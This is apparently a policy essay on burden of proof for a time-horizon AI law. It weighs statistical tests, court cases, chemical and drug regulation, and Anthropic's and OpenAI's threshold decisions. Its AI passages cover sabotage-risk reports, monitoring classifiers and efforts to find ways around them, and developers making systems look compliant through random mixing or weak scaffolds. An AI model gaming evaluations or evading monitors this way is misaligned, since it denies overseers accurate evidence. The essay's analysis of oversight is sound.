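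A time-horizon threshold requires a developer to prove only a limit on capability, so the point about guarantees doesn't apply. The point about access applies if the law restricts release but not internal use, because a company whose system failed to qualify could keep using it while the public could not. *The Conscience Fallacy* cites METR's argument that testing shortly before release is inadequate because risk arises earlier, in development and internal use. A precautionary rule that takes effect only at release would miss that risk and add to the company's advantage.

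### Whether a developer can prove a negative

The claim that a system's 50% horizon is below eight hours is finite, and a developer can prove it to a stated standard. People often object that no one can prove a negative, but that objection is fair against a different kind of demand, such as proof that nobody will ever find a way to misuse a model.

Suppose a law required a direct test of the claim, with one attempt at each of 20 independent eight-hour tasks. A system that passes half of such tasks in the long run has about a 2% chance of passing five or fewer, so a score that low would meet a 95% standard of proof. A system with a true success rate of 20% would score that low about four times in five.

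Long enough tasks are hard to get. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind its original horizon estimates mostly took human contractors eight hours or less. Cotra adds that human completion times for long tasks are more often guessed than measured. A developer could then run the prescribed test perfectly and still face a dispute over whether its "eight-hour" tasks take eight hours. It seems unfair to make developers lose because such tasks don't exist, so a precautionary rule should come with a public duty to build and time them.

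Even a successful proof covers only the setup that the developer tested. Someone may later write a better scaffold that lengthens the same model's time horizon, and no test can measure the effect of software that does not exist yet. The law can require a developer to prove what its system does with a prescribed set of tools and computing budget. If it demands proof for every possible scaffold, the objection about proving a negative is correct.

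### What happens if the statute is silent

If a legislature doesn't assign the burden of proof, existing law determines who carries it. In formal hearings at US federal agencies, section 556(d) of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 places the burden on "the proponent of a rule or order" unless another statute provides otherwise.

In *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that "burden of proof" in the Administrative Procedure Act means the burden of persuasion, so a claimant loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The dissenting justices thought Congress had meant only the burden of production. The case concerned the Department of Labor's "true doubt" rule for certain disability and death benefits, under which the claimant won a tie. An administrative judge had relied on that rule to find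 that a coal miner had black lung disease and was totally disabled by it.

Under a time-horizon law, the burden would depend largely on who counts as the proponent. If an agency seeks an order to restrict a system, the agency is the natural proponent. If developers must apply for a certificate that their systems are below the line, the applicant is. The Court discussed congressional committee reports on the Act that drew a similar distinction. They allowed agencies to require an initial showing from licence applicants, but otherwise gave agencies no right to presume that a person's conduct is unlawful. Two laws with the same eight-hour line could therefore place the burden on opposite sides because one prohibits and the other licenses.

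Even that distinction is open to dispute. The dissent quoted New York bar committees that had complained about the wording in 1945. They wrote that the proponent in a licence hearing seems to be the applicant if the agency grants the licence and the agency if it refuses. The Department of Labor pointed to a regulation that gave claimants the benefit of all reasonable doubt, but the Court found it too ambiguous to displace the Act and left open whether any regulation could. Drafters who want a precautionary rule should therefore state it plainly in the statute.

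International law has a similar default. In the International Court of Justice's *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), Argentina argued that a 1975 treaty on the shared river took a precautionary approach and so reversed the burden of proof. The court held that a party that asserts a fact must establish it, and that a precautionary approach may help to interpret the treaty but does not by itself reverse the burden. It also expected the other party to co-operate by providing evidence in its possession. In a separate opinion, Judge Cançado Trindade criticised the majority for not dwelling on the principles of environmental law that both countries had invoked, including the precautionary principle.

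A preamble that calls an AI law "precautionary" would therefore probably not be enough to put the burden on developers. Neither judgment shows which side should carry the burden, since both courts were interpreting existing laws.

### When non-compliant developers drop out

Even if developers carry the burden of proof, a developer whose system is above the threshold may still apply and hope to pass the test by luck. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask when a regulator can design rules that lead every non-compliant provider to stay out of the market and every compliant one to enter. In their model, a provider pays an entry fee and chooses a licence, which determines how much it can earn, up to a cap, depending on the evidence about its system. The regulator can build these licences from statistical tests that presume non-compliance, which puts the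 burden on the provider.

The fee matters because no test is free of errors. If a non-compliant developer has a 5% chance of winning a licence worth $1 billion, that chance is worth $50 million on average, and a smaller fee would not deter the developer. In general, the fee must be at least the largest possible gain multiplied by the test's rate of false clearance. A 95% standard with a nominal fee could still attract many applicants whose systems are just above the threshold.

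Singh and colleagues prove that suitable rules exist if and only if any random mixture of non-compliant systems and any case exactly on the boundary both count as non-compliant. Mathematicians call a set of probability distributions with these properties a credal set.

A checklist can break this condition. Suppose a law requires a system to pass fewer than half of a set of eight-hour software tasks and fewer than half of a set of eight-hour biology tasks. One system passes 70% in software and 10% in biology, and another does the reverse. Neither system complies, but a developer can comply by sending each task to one of the two at random, which gives a 40% pass rate in each field without weakening either system. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, a provider that mixed three prohibited distributions won a licence when the regulator tested against each one separately, but not when the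 regulator tested against all their mixtures.

The regulator can close the gap by prohibiting the mixtures too, but it will then exclude some honest developers whose single system produces the same results. It can instead replace the checklist with a limit on one weighted average, since the condition holds for such limits. A single time-horizon threshold is close to a limit of this kind. If the law fixes the slope *β* in METR's formula and the set of tasks, the estimated horizon depends only on the weighted share of tasks passed, and the condition holds. But METR estimates the slope from each system's results, so a legislature that adopted its method unchanged would have to check whether the condition still holds. Separate thresholds for different kinds of work would recreate the checklist problem.

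The theorem also assumes that developers act rationally on what they expect to earn and, in its basic form, that they know how their systems will perform. A developer that can't tell which side of the threshold its system is on may apply in good faith. And because the rules depend only on the test evidence, a developer that can use a poor scaffold may make a system above the threshold look compliant. The regulator would have to control how developers run the tests before it could rely on the fee to deter those with systems above the threshold from applying.

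## How AI developers decide when they cannot rule a capability out

Some AI developers already apply a version of the precautionary rule to themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set capability thresholds and specify safeguards for models that reach them. Most of these thresholds concern dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, rather than the length of tasks a model can complete. But both companies have had to classify models when test results were inconclusive, and their decisions show how a precautionary rule works when the developer applies it.

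### Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons, May 2025

Under one of Anthropic's thresholds, a model needs AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic applied these protections to Claude Opus 4 before it had determined that the model needed them. It explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard". Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, which examines whether the tests supported the decision, quotes a firmer version: "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible".

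Anthropic's policy put the burden on showing that a model is below the threshold. Anthropic explained in its announcement at the time that it must also apply the higher protections to any model it has not yet found to be "sufficiently far below" the threshold. A model therefore had to be below the threshold by a margin to avoid those protections, though Anthropic did not specify the margin in the announcement.

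The most direct evidence came from a trial of how much Opus 4 helped novices with the steps towards acquiring a biological weapon. Biosecurity experts graded the results, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. *Primers • Claude 4* reports scores of 25% for the control group and 63% for the group with Opus 4, each ±13 percentage points. Opus 4 multiplied the score by 2.53, which was below the limit of 2.8 that Anthropic had set.

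If the 13 points are 95% intervals, the multiplier's 95% interval is roughly 1.4 to 4.4. The limit is well inside that range, so neither side of a legal dispute could have met a 95% standard. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, had a multiplier of 1.70. With similar errors, its one-sided upper bound would be about 2.8, right at the limit. Anthropic judged that Sonnet 4 did not approach the threshold. The two decisions are close to what a precautionary rule at 95% confidence would have produced.

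Other tests gave conflicting results. Some outside testers reported that Opus 4's performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried before. But Anthropic found that Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, when its threshold was 27 and the previous model had beaten them on 18. Opus 4 also beat the experts' average on a virology test, but the previous model had too, so the test no longer helped to distinguish safe models from dangerous ones.

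Anthropic released Opus 4 despite the classification, but with added protections. It used classifiers, separate language models that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of material on biological weapons, and paid people to report ways around them. Vetted users could get exemptions from the classifiers. Anthropic also added more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights. Applying these protections unnecessarily uses some extra computing and blocks some legitimate questions, and Anthropic said it might lift them if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold. If a time-horizon law banned systems above its threshold, the same uncertainty would prevent a developer from offering its product.

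Anthropic's reasons were partly practical. Determining whether a model has crossed a threshold takes longer as the model gets closer to it, and the company wanted experience running the protections before they were required.

Anthropic also had a threshold much like a time-horizon line. Its 2025 checkpoint for autonomy was the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. In one test, models had to write a program that removes near-duplicate lines from a file, and a success rate below 20% would count towards ruling the ability out. Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 attempts and Sonnet 4 in 8 of 29. A model with a true success rate of exactly 20% would do at least as well as Sonnet 4 about one time in five, so Sonnet 4's score is weak evidence that its true rate was above 20%. Anthropic compared the raw rates with 20%, found both models above it,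 and called the test "no longer valid as a rule-out evaluation". A statute should not let a developer decide to retire a test that its own model has just passed.

### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out multi-step research. Under OpenAI's framework, a model has "High" capability in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the agent could do this, but it treated the agent as High.

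The biosecurity group SecureBio gave the agent ten very hard questions that required searching the literature. It answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. On 15 hard virology questions, it did no better than o3. Seven invited experts rated its success at about 7.7 out of 10 on the tasks they tried, but also found mistakes that could set back a fairly experienced person by months. OpenAI treated its test scores as lower bounds on the agent's ability.

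OpenAI's main argument was that its earlier models had been "on the cusp" of High, so a series of improvements could take a model past the threshold even if each looked minor. Comparing each model only with the one before it can miss this accumulation. On one of Anthropic's biology tests, Opus 4 scored 0.45 ± 0.08 and its predecessor 0.41 ± 0.1. That difference is within the margin of error, but ten gains of the same size would exceed it. Anthropic recognised the same danger and declined to treat the test as strong evidence that Opus 4 was below the next level, ASL-4.

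Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without comprehensive safeguards. The safeguards included training it to refuse dangerous requests and flagging suspicious ones for expert review. OpenAI did not extend the precaution to cybersecurity. In that area, the agent performed about as well as o3, and neither could complete a simulated attack on a company network without being given part of the solution.

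Evidence can be quite strong without being "definitive". A regulator with the burden of proof might have proved its case with the same evidence if the standard were low enough, so the ChatGPT agent decision is a less clear example of the precautionary rule than Anthropic's. OpenAI's wording still became routine. OpenAI used almost the same sentence for gpt-5-thinking, and in 2026 it treated GPT-5.5 Instant as High in both biology and cybersecurity, the first time it had done so for an Instant model.

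### Decisions in 2026

Anthropic now has two biology thresholds, a lower one for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel kinds. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as reaching the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one.

Anthropic's thresholds for AI research are closer to a time-horizon threshold, because they depend on how much work a model can do without people. One of them, AI R&D-4, is the ability to fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. In February 2026 the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so took more subjective judgment than it would like. Anthropic had already promised a report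 on sabotage risk for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so Opus 4.6 got much of the risk analysis that crossing the threshold would have required.

Less depends on the classification under that approach, but someone still has to check the analysis. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected to the sample size, questions and framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence.

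By August the dispute was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the private figures.

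According to Brinsa, METR suggested that calling the acceleration roughly two would have been more informative than calling it less than two. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it "plausible" that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

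No available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2. Under Anthropic's 2025 approach to biology, a central estimate just below the threshold would have counted as a failure to rule the capability out. In August 2026, for a different risk, the company relied on its best estimate instead, which is closer to placing the burden of proof on a regulator under the preponderance standard.

On November 10, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company said the finding was "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Its policy allows a finding on either basis. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold had already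 been crossed.

Classifying a system by its expected capabilities lets a developer act before a test could prove that the system has them. A time-horizon law could likewise apply its restrictions once the trend indicates that the next generation of systems will exceed the threshold. The trend in horizons is more certain than any single model's horizon, but a developer could fairly object that its own system is behind the trend.

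### Burden, standard and judge in each decision

None of the companies framed its decision in legal terms, so the burdens and standards in this table are inferences from what they did and wrote.

| Decision | Implied burden | Implied standard | Who judged | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, biology, May 2025 | Show that it is below | "Clearly ruling out" the risk | Anthropic | ASL-3 protections; release went ahead |
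| ChatGPT agent, biology, July 2025 | Probably to show that it is below | Less than "definitive evidence" is enough to restrict | OpenAI | High safeguards; release went ahead |
| Claude Opus 4.6, AI research, February 2026 | Show that it is below | Confidence, partly subjective | Anthropic | A sabotage risk report, already promised |
| Research speed-up, August 2026 | Show that it is above | Best estimate | Anthropic; METR later found it plausible that the models had crossed the early warning threshold | Anthropic reported a speed-up below two |
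| Claude Opus 5.5, lower biology threshold, September 2026 | Probably to show that it is below | No figure | Anthropic | Anthropic treated the threshold as reached |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, higher biology threshold, November 2026 | Unclear | Overall judgment | Anthropic | The higher threshold's requirements did not apply |
| AI-accelerated progress, November 2026 | An expected crossing is enough | No figure | Anthropic | Anthropic declared the threshold met |

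In every row, the developer both presents the evidence and judges whether it is persuasive, whereas a burden of persuasion normally means convincing somebody else. A company that only has to convince itself can choose the tests, decide when to stop testing, and rewrite the threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects AI companies to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act as if a model had crossed it when the model is obviously risky but technically below. Discretion can therefore make a policy safer in practice than it is on paper, but people outside the company can't rely on that.

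Outsiders also have trouble checking what follows from a classification. The critique *ChatGPT Agent* points out that OpenAI did not say whether it had put its High security controls in place, and that outsiders could hardly have disproved a claim that it had. Even a sincere developer can be wrong about whether its safeguards are working. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August that its classifiers had an eleven-month gap it had not noticed earlier, and it revised its assessment of chemical and biological risk as a result. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to embed independent evaluators with access similar to its internal risk teams'. These evaluators could catch such failures, though Anthropic would still make the classification.

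Neither company attached a confidence level to these decisions. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it could not "clearly" rule out the risk from Opus 4, and later said of the same decision that it could no longer "confidently" do so. These words could describe quite different probabilities. OpenAI publishes 95% intervals for some test scores but did not say how they should affect a classification. It warns that the intervals can be too narrow because they reflect variation between attempts at the same problems and not the choice of problems. Read literally, "cannot rule out" is true of almost any model, since no finite test reduces the chance of a dangerous capability to zero.

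The "cannot rule out" standard also becomes less useful for telling models apart as measurement gets worse. Once every strong model passes a test, a strict precautionary rule restricts them all. In biology, OpenAI has moved some way in that direction by extending its High safeguards to more of its products. In AI research, Anthropic's best task-based tests had stopped being informative by August, so the company relied more on judgment and kept its risk rating at "low", though with less confidence. One plausible reason for the difference is that a filter for questions about biological weapons affects few customers, while limits on using AI for research would slow a developer's main work. A statute could remove this discretion by setting in advance how to classify a model when the evidence is inconclusive.

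### What Anthropic proposes to measure

A shared limit on AI progress would need a measure that several companies could apply. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic on December 4, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that loss is useful for research but that a limit based on it would miss what models learn in the later stage, reinforcement learning.

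*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures behind this objection. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical losses, between about 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. A cap on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

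Kaplan thinks loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. A regulator could therefore use a low loss as evidence that a model is above a threshold, but a developer could not use a high loss to prove that its model is below it. Developers could also manipulate their loss figures. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, suggest that someone could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would make it bad at predicting ordinary text. Kaplan adds that a limit on pretraining alone could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

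Kaplan proposes tracking loss alongside a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. External auditors working inside the companies would verify the results. The measures could support a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that developers wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research. Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a model of AI progress to estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. A wrong classification would have much milder consequences under such a rule than under a ban.

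Neither Faisal's account of the proposal nor 凤凰网科技's gives a trigger value or a margin for error. METR's work at Anthropic suggests how large the margin would have to be. Brinsa reports that in METR's main analysis, scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If a law set its trigger at twice the earlier rate and required each side to use a confidence interval with the same relative errors, a developer would need a measured acceleration below about 1.4 to show that it was under the trigger, and a regulator would need one above about 2.5 to show that the developer was over it.

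Even that band leaves out part of the uncertainty. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A law that used this trigger would therefore have to specify that assumption too.

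## Results under chemical, drug and workplace safety laws

AI companies have been classifying their own models for only a few years, but laws on chemicals, workplaces and medicines have assigned the burden of proof for decades, sometimes to the regulator and sometimes to the company. The results of these laws give some idea of the drawbacks of each choice.

### Existing chemicals under the regulator's burden

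The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) governs industrial chemicals such as solvents and flame retardants. More than 62,000 chemicals already in commerce could stay there without review (Bergeson and Engler, *TSCA Chemical Safety*, 2026). To restrict one of them, EPA had to find that the chemical presented an "unreasonable risk" to health or the environment, and to support that finding with substantial evidence if anyone sued. A chemical that nobody had studied therefore remained legal.

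EPA restricted five existing chemicals or classes of chemicals out of tens of thousands, according to *Chemical Regulation*, a 2013 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. That count overstates what EPA proved, because Congress had ordered the phase-out of PCBs in the act itself and a court overturned most of the asbestos rule.

The burden of persuasion was only part of the problem. According to GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994), EPA also had to compile the data on existing chemicals, and had reviewed the risks of about 2% of them. It couldn't order a company to test an existing chemical until it had shown, using information about risk or about production and exposure, that the chemical warranted testing. Three decades after the act passed, EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 chemicals. It also tended to leave chemical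 risks to other laws, which would have kept the number of restrictions down no matter who bore the burden. An AI regulator would avoid the worst of these problems if it could demand test runs from any developer without first showing that they were warranted.

### Why EPA lost its asbestos ban

EPA began work on asbestos in 1979, reviewed more than 100 studies, and in 1989 issued a rule to phase out almost all asbestos products. It estimated that the rule would save 148 or 202 lives, depending on whether it discounted future benefits, at a cost of about $450 million to $800 million. Companies sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) the Fifth Circuit sent the rule back to the agency.

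The court did not doubt that asbestos causes cancer. Its main objection was that EPA had not ruled out milder rules. TSCA required EPA to use the "least burdensome" requirements that would give adequate protection, so EPA could justify a ban only by showing that nothing milder would be adequate. EPA had compared a ban with no new regulation, but had not estimated how many lives warning labels or stricter workplace rules would save, or at what cost. The five versions of the ban it considered differed only in their dates.

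The judges also criticised EPA's calculations. A ban on asbestos pipe would have saved about three lives for $128 million to $227 million, or roughly $43 million to $76 million per life. EPA answered that the ban would save more lives after 2000, but its calculation stopped at that year, and the court refused to let EPA justify unlimited costs with benefits it had chosen not to quantify. EPA had also declined to consider the harm from materials that would replace asbestos, some of them known carcinogens. It had revealed one of its methods for estimating exposure only after the hearings closed, too late for critics to respond.

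EPA had banned some products that had no good substitute, and argued that companies could apply for a waiver if none appeared. The Fifth Circuit rejected this argument because a waiver procedure puts the burden on the applicant, and EPA could not use it to lighten its own burden of justifying the ban. An AI regulator that carries the burden of proof might meet the same objection if it restricted a whole class of systems and left each developer to argue for an exemption.

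The standard of proof in the case, substantial evidence, was not especially high. It requires what a reasonable mind might accept as adequate, which the court noted can be "something less than the weight of the evidence". EPA lost because it had to prove so many things: the risk, the inadequacy of every milder measure, the balance of costs and benefits, and the safety of the substitutes. A regulator would have a much easier task if the statute required it to prove only that a system's horizon exceeds eight hours. If the statute also required proof that monitoring or licensing would not be enough, a lower standard of proof might not help much.

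Rothschild (2024) writes that people long considered TSCA a dead letter after the decision. EPA waited until April 2022 to propose new limits on asbestos still in use.

### The 2026 methylene chloride ruling

In 2016 Congress removed the "least burdensome" wording, but EPA still had to show that an existing chemical presented an unreasonable risk. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Mull Impact of EPA’s Worker Safety Issue in Solvent Rule* (2025), the first court challenge to a rule under the amended law concerned methylene chloride, a solvent used in paint strippers. EPA's 2024 rule banned 40 of the solvent's 53 uses and allowed the other 13 under strict controls. The Fifth Circuit struck the rule down in September 2026.

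EPA had made a single finding for methylene chloride as a whole, but the court required one for each use, as Jones (2026) reports in *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*. EPA's original evaluation in 2020 had gone use by use. It found an unreasonable risk to health in 47 uses and none in the other six, according to Bergeson (2026), in *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review and Vacates Methylene Chloride*. A time-horizon law could face a similar dispute over whether the regulator must prove its case for a model in general or for each product built on it.

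The court also held that substantial evidence did not support EPA's assumption that workers wore no protective equipment. In its early evaluations, EPA had generally assumed that workers had such equipment and used it properly. According to GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), EPA dropped this assumption in 2021 on the grounds that some employers break the rules and that the rules don't cover some workers, such as the self-employed. An AI regulator would face the same kind of choice in deciding which scaffold to test a model with. If it assumed that users would build a much better scaffold than the developer's, it would need evidence that they do, or a statute requiring the assumption.

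EPA's choice not to defend certain policies in court may have contributed to the loss. Bloomberg Law reported that judges asked about those policies at the June 2025 hearing. When the regulator carries the burden, a change of government can weaken a case already in court.

Bergeson (2026) concludes in *The East Fork Decision* that EPA can't dismiss information in its record without a strong justification. Under a time-horizon law, the same rule would cover a developer's own test results, even if the regulator thought the developer had made little effort to get the best performance from its system.

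### New chemicals after 2016

Congress made a larger change for new chemicals. Under the original act, a company notified EPA and could start production 90 days later unless EPA found an unreasonable risk and acted. Since 2016 the company has had to wait until EPA makes a finding on the risk and imposes any restrictions it requires, so the chemical stays off the market if EPA does nothing.

EPA told GAO that before the amendment it had made formal findings on only about 20% of submissions. After the amendment, it had to make one for every chemical a company wanted to produce, and its budget stayed about level for six years. GAO reports these results for ordinary new-chemical notices, using EPA's figures:

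| Year completed | Decisions | Finished within 90 days | Took more than 180 days | Allowed without restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 322 | 7% | 53% | 12% |
| 2018 | 207 | 3% | 89% | 27% |
| 2019 | 292 | 14% | 69% | 82% |
| 2020 | 237 | 8% | 70% | 55% |
| 2021 | 85 | 6% | 71% | 42% |

EPA disputes that it missed these deadlines, because in almost every case the company had agreed to suspend the 90-day clock. A company that needs EPA's approval has little choice but to agree, so the suspensions don't show that the delays were harmless. EPA blamed the delays on a shortage of staff and money. In June 2022 the new chemicals division had two human health assessors, and EPA estimated that the programme had half the resources it needed. Some companies also caused delays by sending missing information late, which forced EPA to redo its assessments.

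The slow reviews almost never ended in a refusal, so for most chemicals the main burden of the new rule was delay. Between June 2016 and May 2022, EPA prohibited none of these chemicals outright and barred only 13 until the company supplied more data. About 55% of the chemicals it decided on could go on sale with restrictions and 44% without. These figures understate the effect of the reviews, because companies also withdrew 380 notices of various kinds, and some of those companies may have expected to lose.

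The last column of the table shows that the share of chemicals EPA allowed without restrictions rose from 12% to 82% in two years under the same statute. Part of the rise may reflect how EPA categorized its decisions, since the category includes some chemicals whose new uses it controlled by a separate rule. But a law that requires a finding without defining how sure the agency must be gives the agency's leaders a lot of discretion.

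Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that 571 submissions were still in the queue on June 1, 2026, down from 584 in January. It counts only 13 findings that year that a chemical or new use was unlikely to present an unreasonable risk. The American Chemistry Council, which represents manufacturers, counted 446 new chemicals under review in early 2026, 307 of which had been waiting a year or more.

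Industry groups told GAO that new chemicals are typically safer than the ones they replace, so delaying them can prolong exposure to more harmful ones. An environmental group answered that the law is meant to ensure a thorough review and shouldn't be judged by speed. The industry argument also applies to AI if a restricted system would have replaced a less reliable one, but it is weaker for a system that can do things no earlier system could.

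### "No data, no market" in the European Union

The European Union's REACH regulation, in force since 2007, also requires evidence for chemicals already in use. Under a rule headed "No data, no market", a company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance per year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply safety data. By the last main deadline, in May 2018, companies had filed almost 90,000 registrations covering about 21,500 substances. In the United States, EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 substances under TSCA.

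In 2018 the European agency found important safety information missing from about three quarters of the dossiers it checked in detail. It chose dossiers that gave it some reason for concern, so the share among all registrations was probably lower. But a company could sell its product for years with an incomplete dossier, because registration required only a basic completeness check. The regulation originally required the agency to examine just 5% of dossiers in depth, and the EU raised this to 20% in 2020.

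The European Commission estimated in 2003 that testing and registration would cost industry about €2.3 billion over 11 years. A later evaluation for the Commission estimated that meeting the first registration deadline alone, in 2010, cost about €2.1 billion. Companies that make the same substance must share data from animal tests, which costs less than testing separately.

REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, divides the burden of proof between companies and authorities. Companies must produce evidence when they register a substance, but authorities that want to restrict it must still show an unacceptable risk. Companies carry the burden of persuasion mainly for a list of especially hazardous substances, which they may use after a cut-off date only if they apply for authorisation and justify the use. A time-horizon law could similarly require every developer above some size to file test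 results, but require only those with the strongest systems to prove that those systems are below the threshold.

In 2009 testimony calling for a lighter burden on EPA, GAO contrasted the United States, where an asbestos ban had failed, with the EU, which had largely banned the material. But the EU adopted its ban in 1999, eight years before REACH took effect and moved the burden to industry, so the contrast is not evidence for REACH.

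### The benzene case

Benzene, a component of petrol and a raw material for plastics, causes leukaemia at high exposures. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the workplace limit from 10 parts per million to 1. It had little direct evidence of harm at 10 parts per million and relied instead on a policy of assuming that no level of a carcinogen is safe unless industry proves otherwise, and so setting the limit as low as feasible.

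The U.S. Supreme Court set the new limit aside in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). In a plurality opinion, four of the five justices in the majority held that the statute put the burden of proof on OSHA, and that the agency couldn't shift it to industry by adopting a policy. OSHA had to show that long-term exposure at 10 parts per million more likely than not presented a significant risk. But the plurality added that OSHA did not need "anything approaching scientific certainty", and that it could use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

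These statements are compatible because OSHA had to prove a risk, and a risk is a probability. The plurality suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of death would clearly not be significant, while a reasonable person might well consider one in a thousand significant. Suppose the evidence makes it 60% likely that a working lifetime of exposure at the old limit kills at least one worker in a thousand, and 40% likely that it does almost no harm. That evidence would not be scientific proof that the old limit was dangerous, but it would satisfy a more-likely-than-not standard because the chance of a significant risk is above half. OSHA would not have to identify any worker whom benzene had killed at that level.

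Cautious assumptions also make the agency's burden easier to meet. If two models of how benzene causes cancer both have respectable support, OSHA may use the one that predicts more deaths to decide whether the risk is significant. The agency still has the burden of persuasion, but some of the scientific uncertainty counts against the company. There are limits, however, and in the methylene chloride case the Fifth Circuit rejected EPA's cautious assumption about protective equipment for lack of evidence.

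OSHA then estimated that 45 years of work at the old limit would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, compared with about 10 at 1 part per million, and in 1987 it adopted the lower limit again. The ruling had delayed that limit by seven years, during which many workers had weaker protection than OSHA thought they needed. OSHA succeeded where EPA failed with asbestos partly because it could meet its burden with one kind of study. It had to show a significant risk and a feasible limit, but not that every milder measure would fail.

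### Drugs: proof by the sponsor

US drug law switched defaults much earlier. Under a 1938 statute, a manufacturer submitted evidence of a drug's safety and could begin selling it after a set period unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. The 1962 amendments required FDA approval before sale and made the applicant prove that the drug works. Like TSCA, the drug statute calls for "substantial evidence", but it defines this as adequate and well-controlled investigations, a far more demanding standard than TSCA's.

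The FDA traditionally read the plural "investigations" as at least two convincing trials. Each trial's result usually has to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Half of that 5% covers results in which the drug looks harmful, so an ineffective drug has at most about a 2.5% chance (one in 40) of appearing beneficial in one trial, and about one in 1,600 of doing so in two independent trials.

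The law also applied to drugs that the FDA had cleared for safety alone between 1938 and 1962, and the review of those drugs provides the best available evidence of what the older rule had let through. Expert panels from the National Academy of Sciences began the review in 1966. By 1984 the FDA had found 2,225 of 3,443 products effective and 1,051 (about 31%) not effective, with 167 still undecided. Many of the products found not effective had never had a good trial, so some of them may have helped patients.

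Critics argued that the amendments delayed good drugs as well as bad ones. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that they had cut the number of new drugs reaching the US market by more than half, and that patients had lost more from this than they gained. The number of new drugs did fall, but the cause is harder to establish, because the fall began before 1962 and countries without the same law also saw fewer new drugs in the 1960s. Other researchers found that doctors in Britain could prescribe many new medicines years before American doctors, which is better evidence that the American rules caused some delay.

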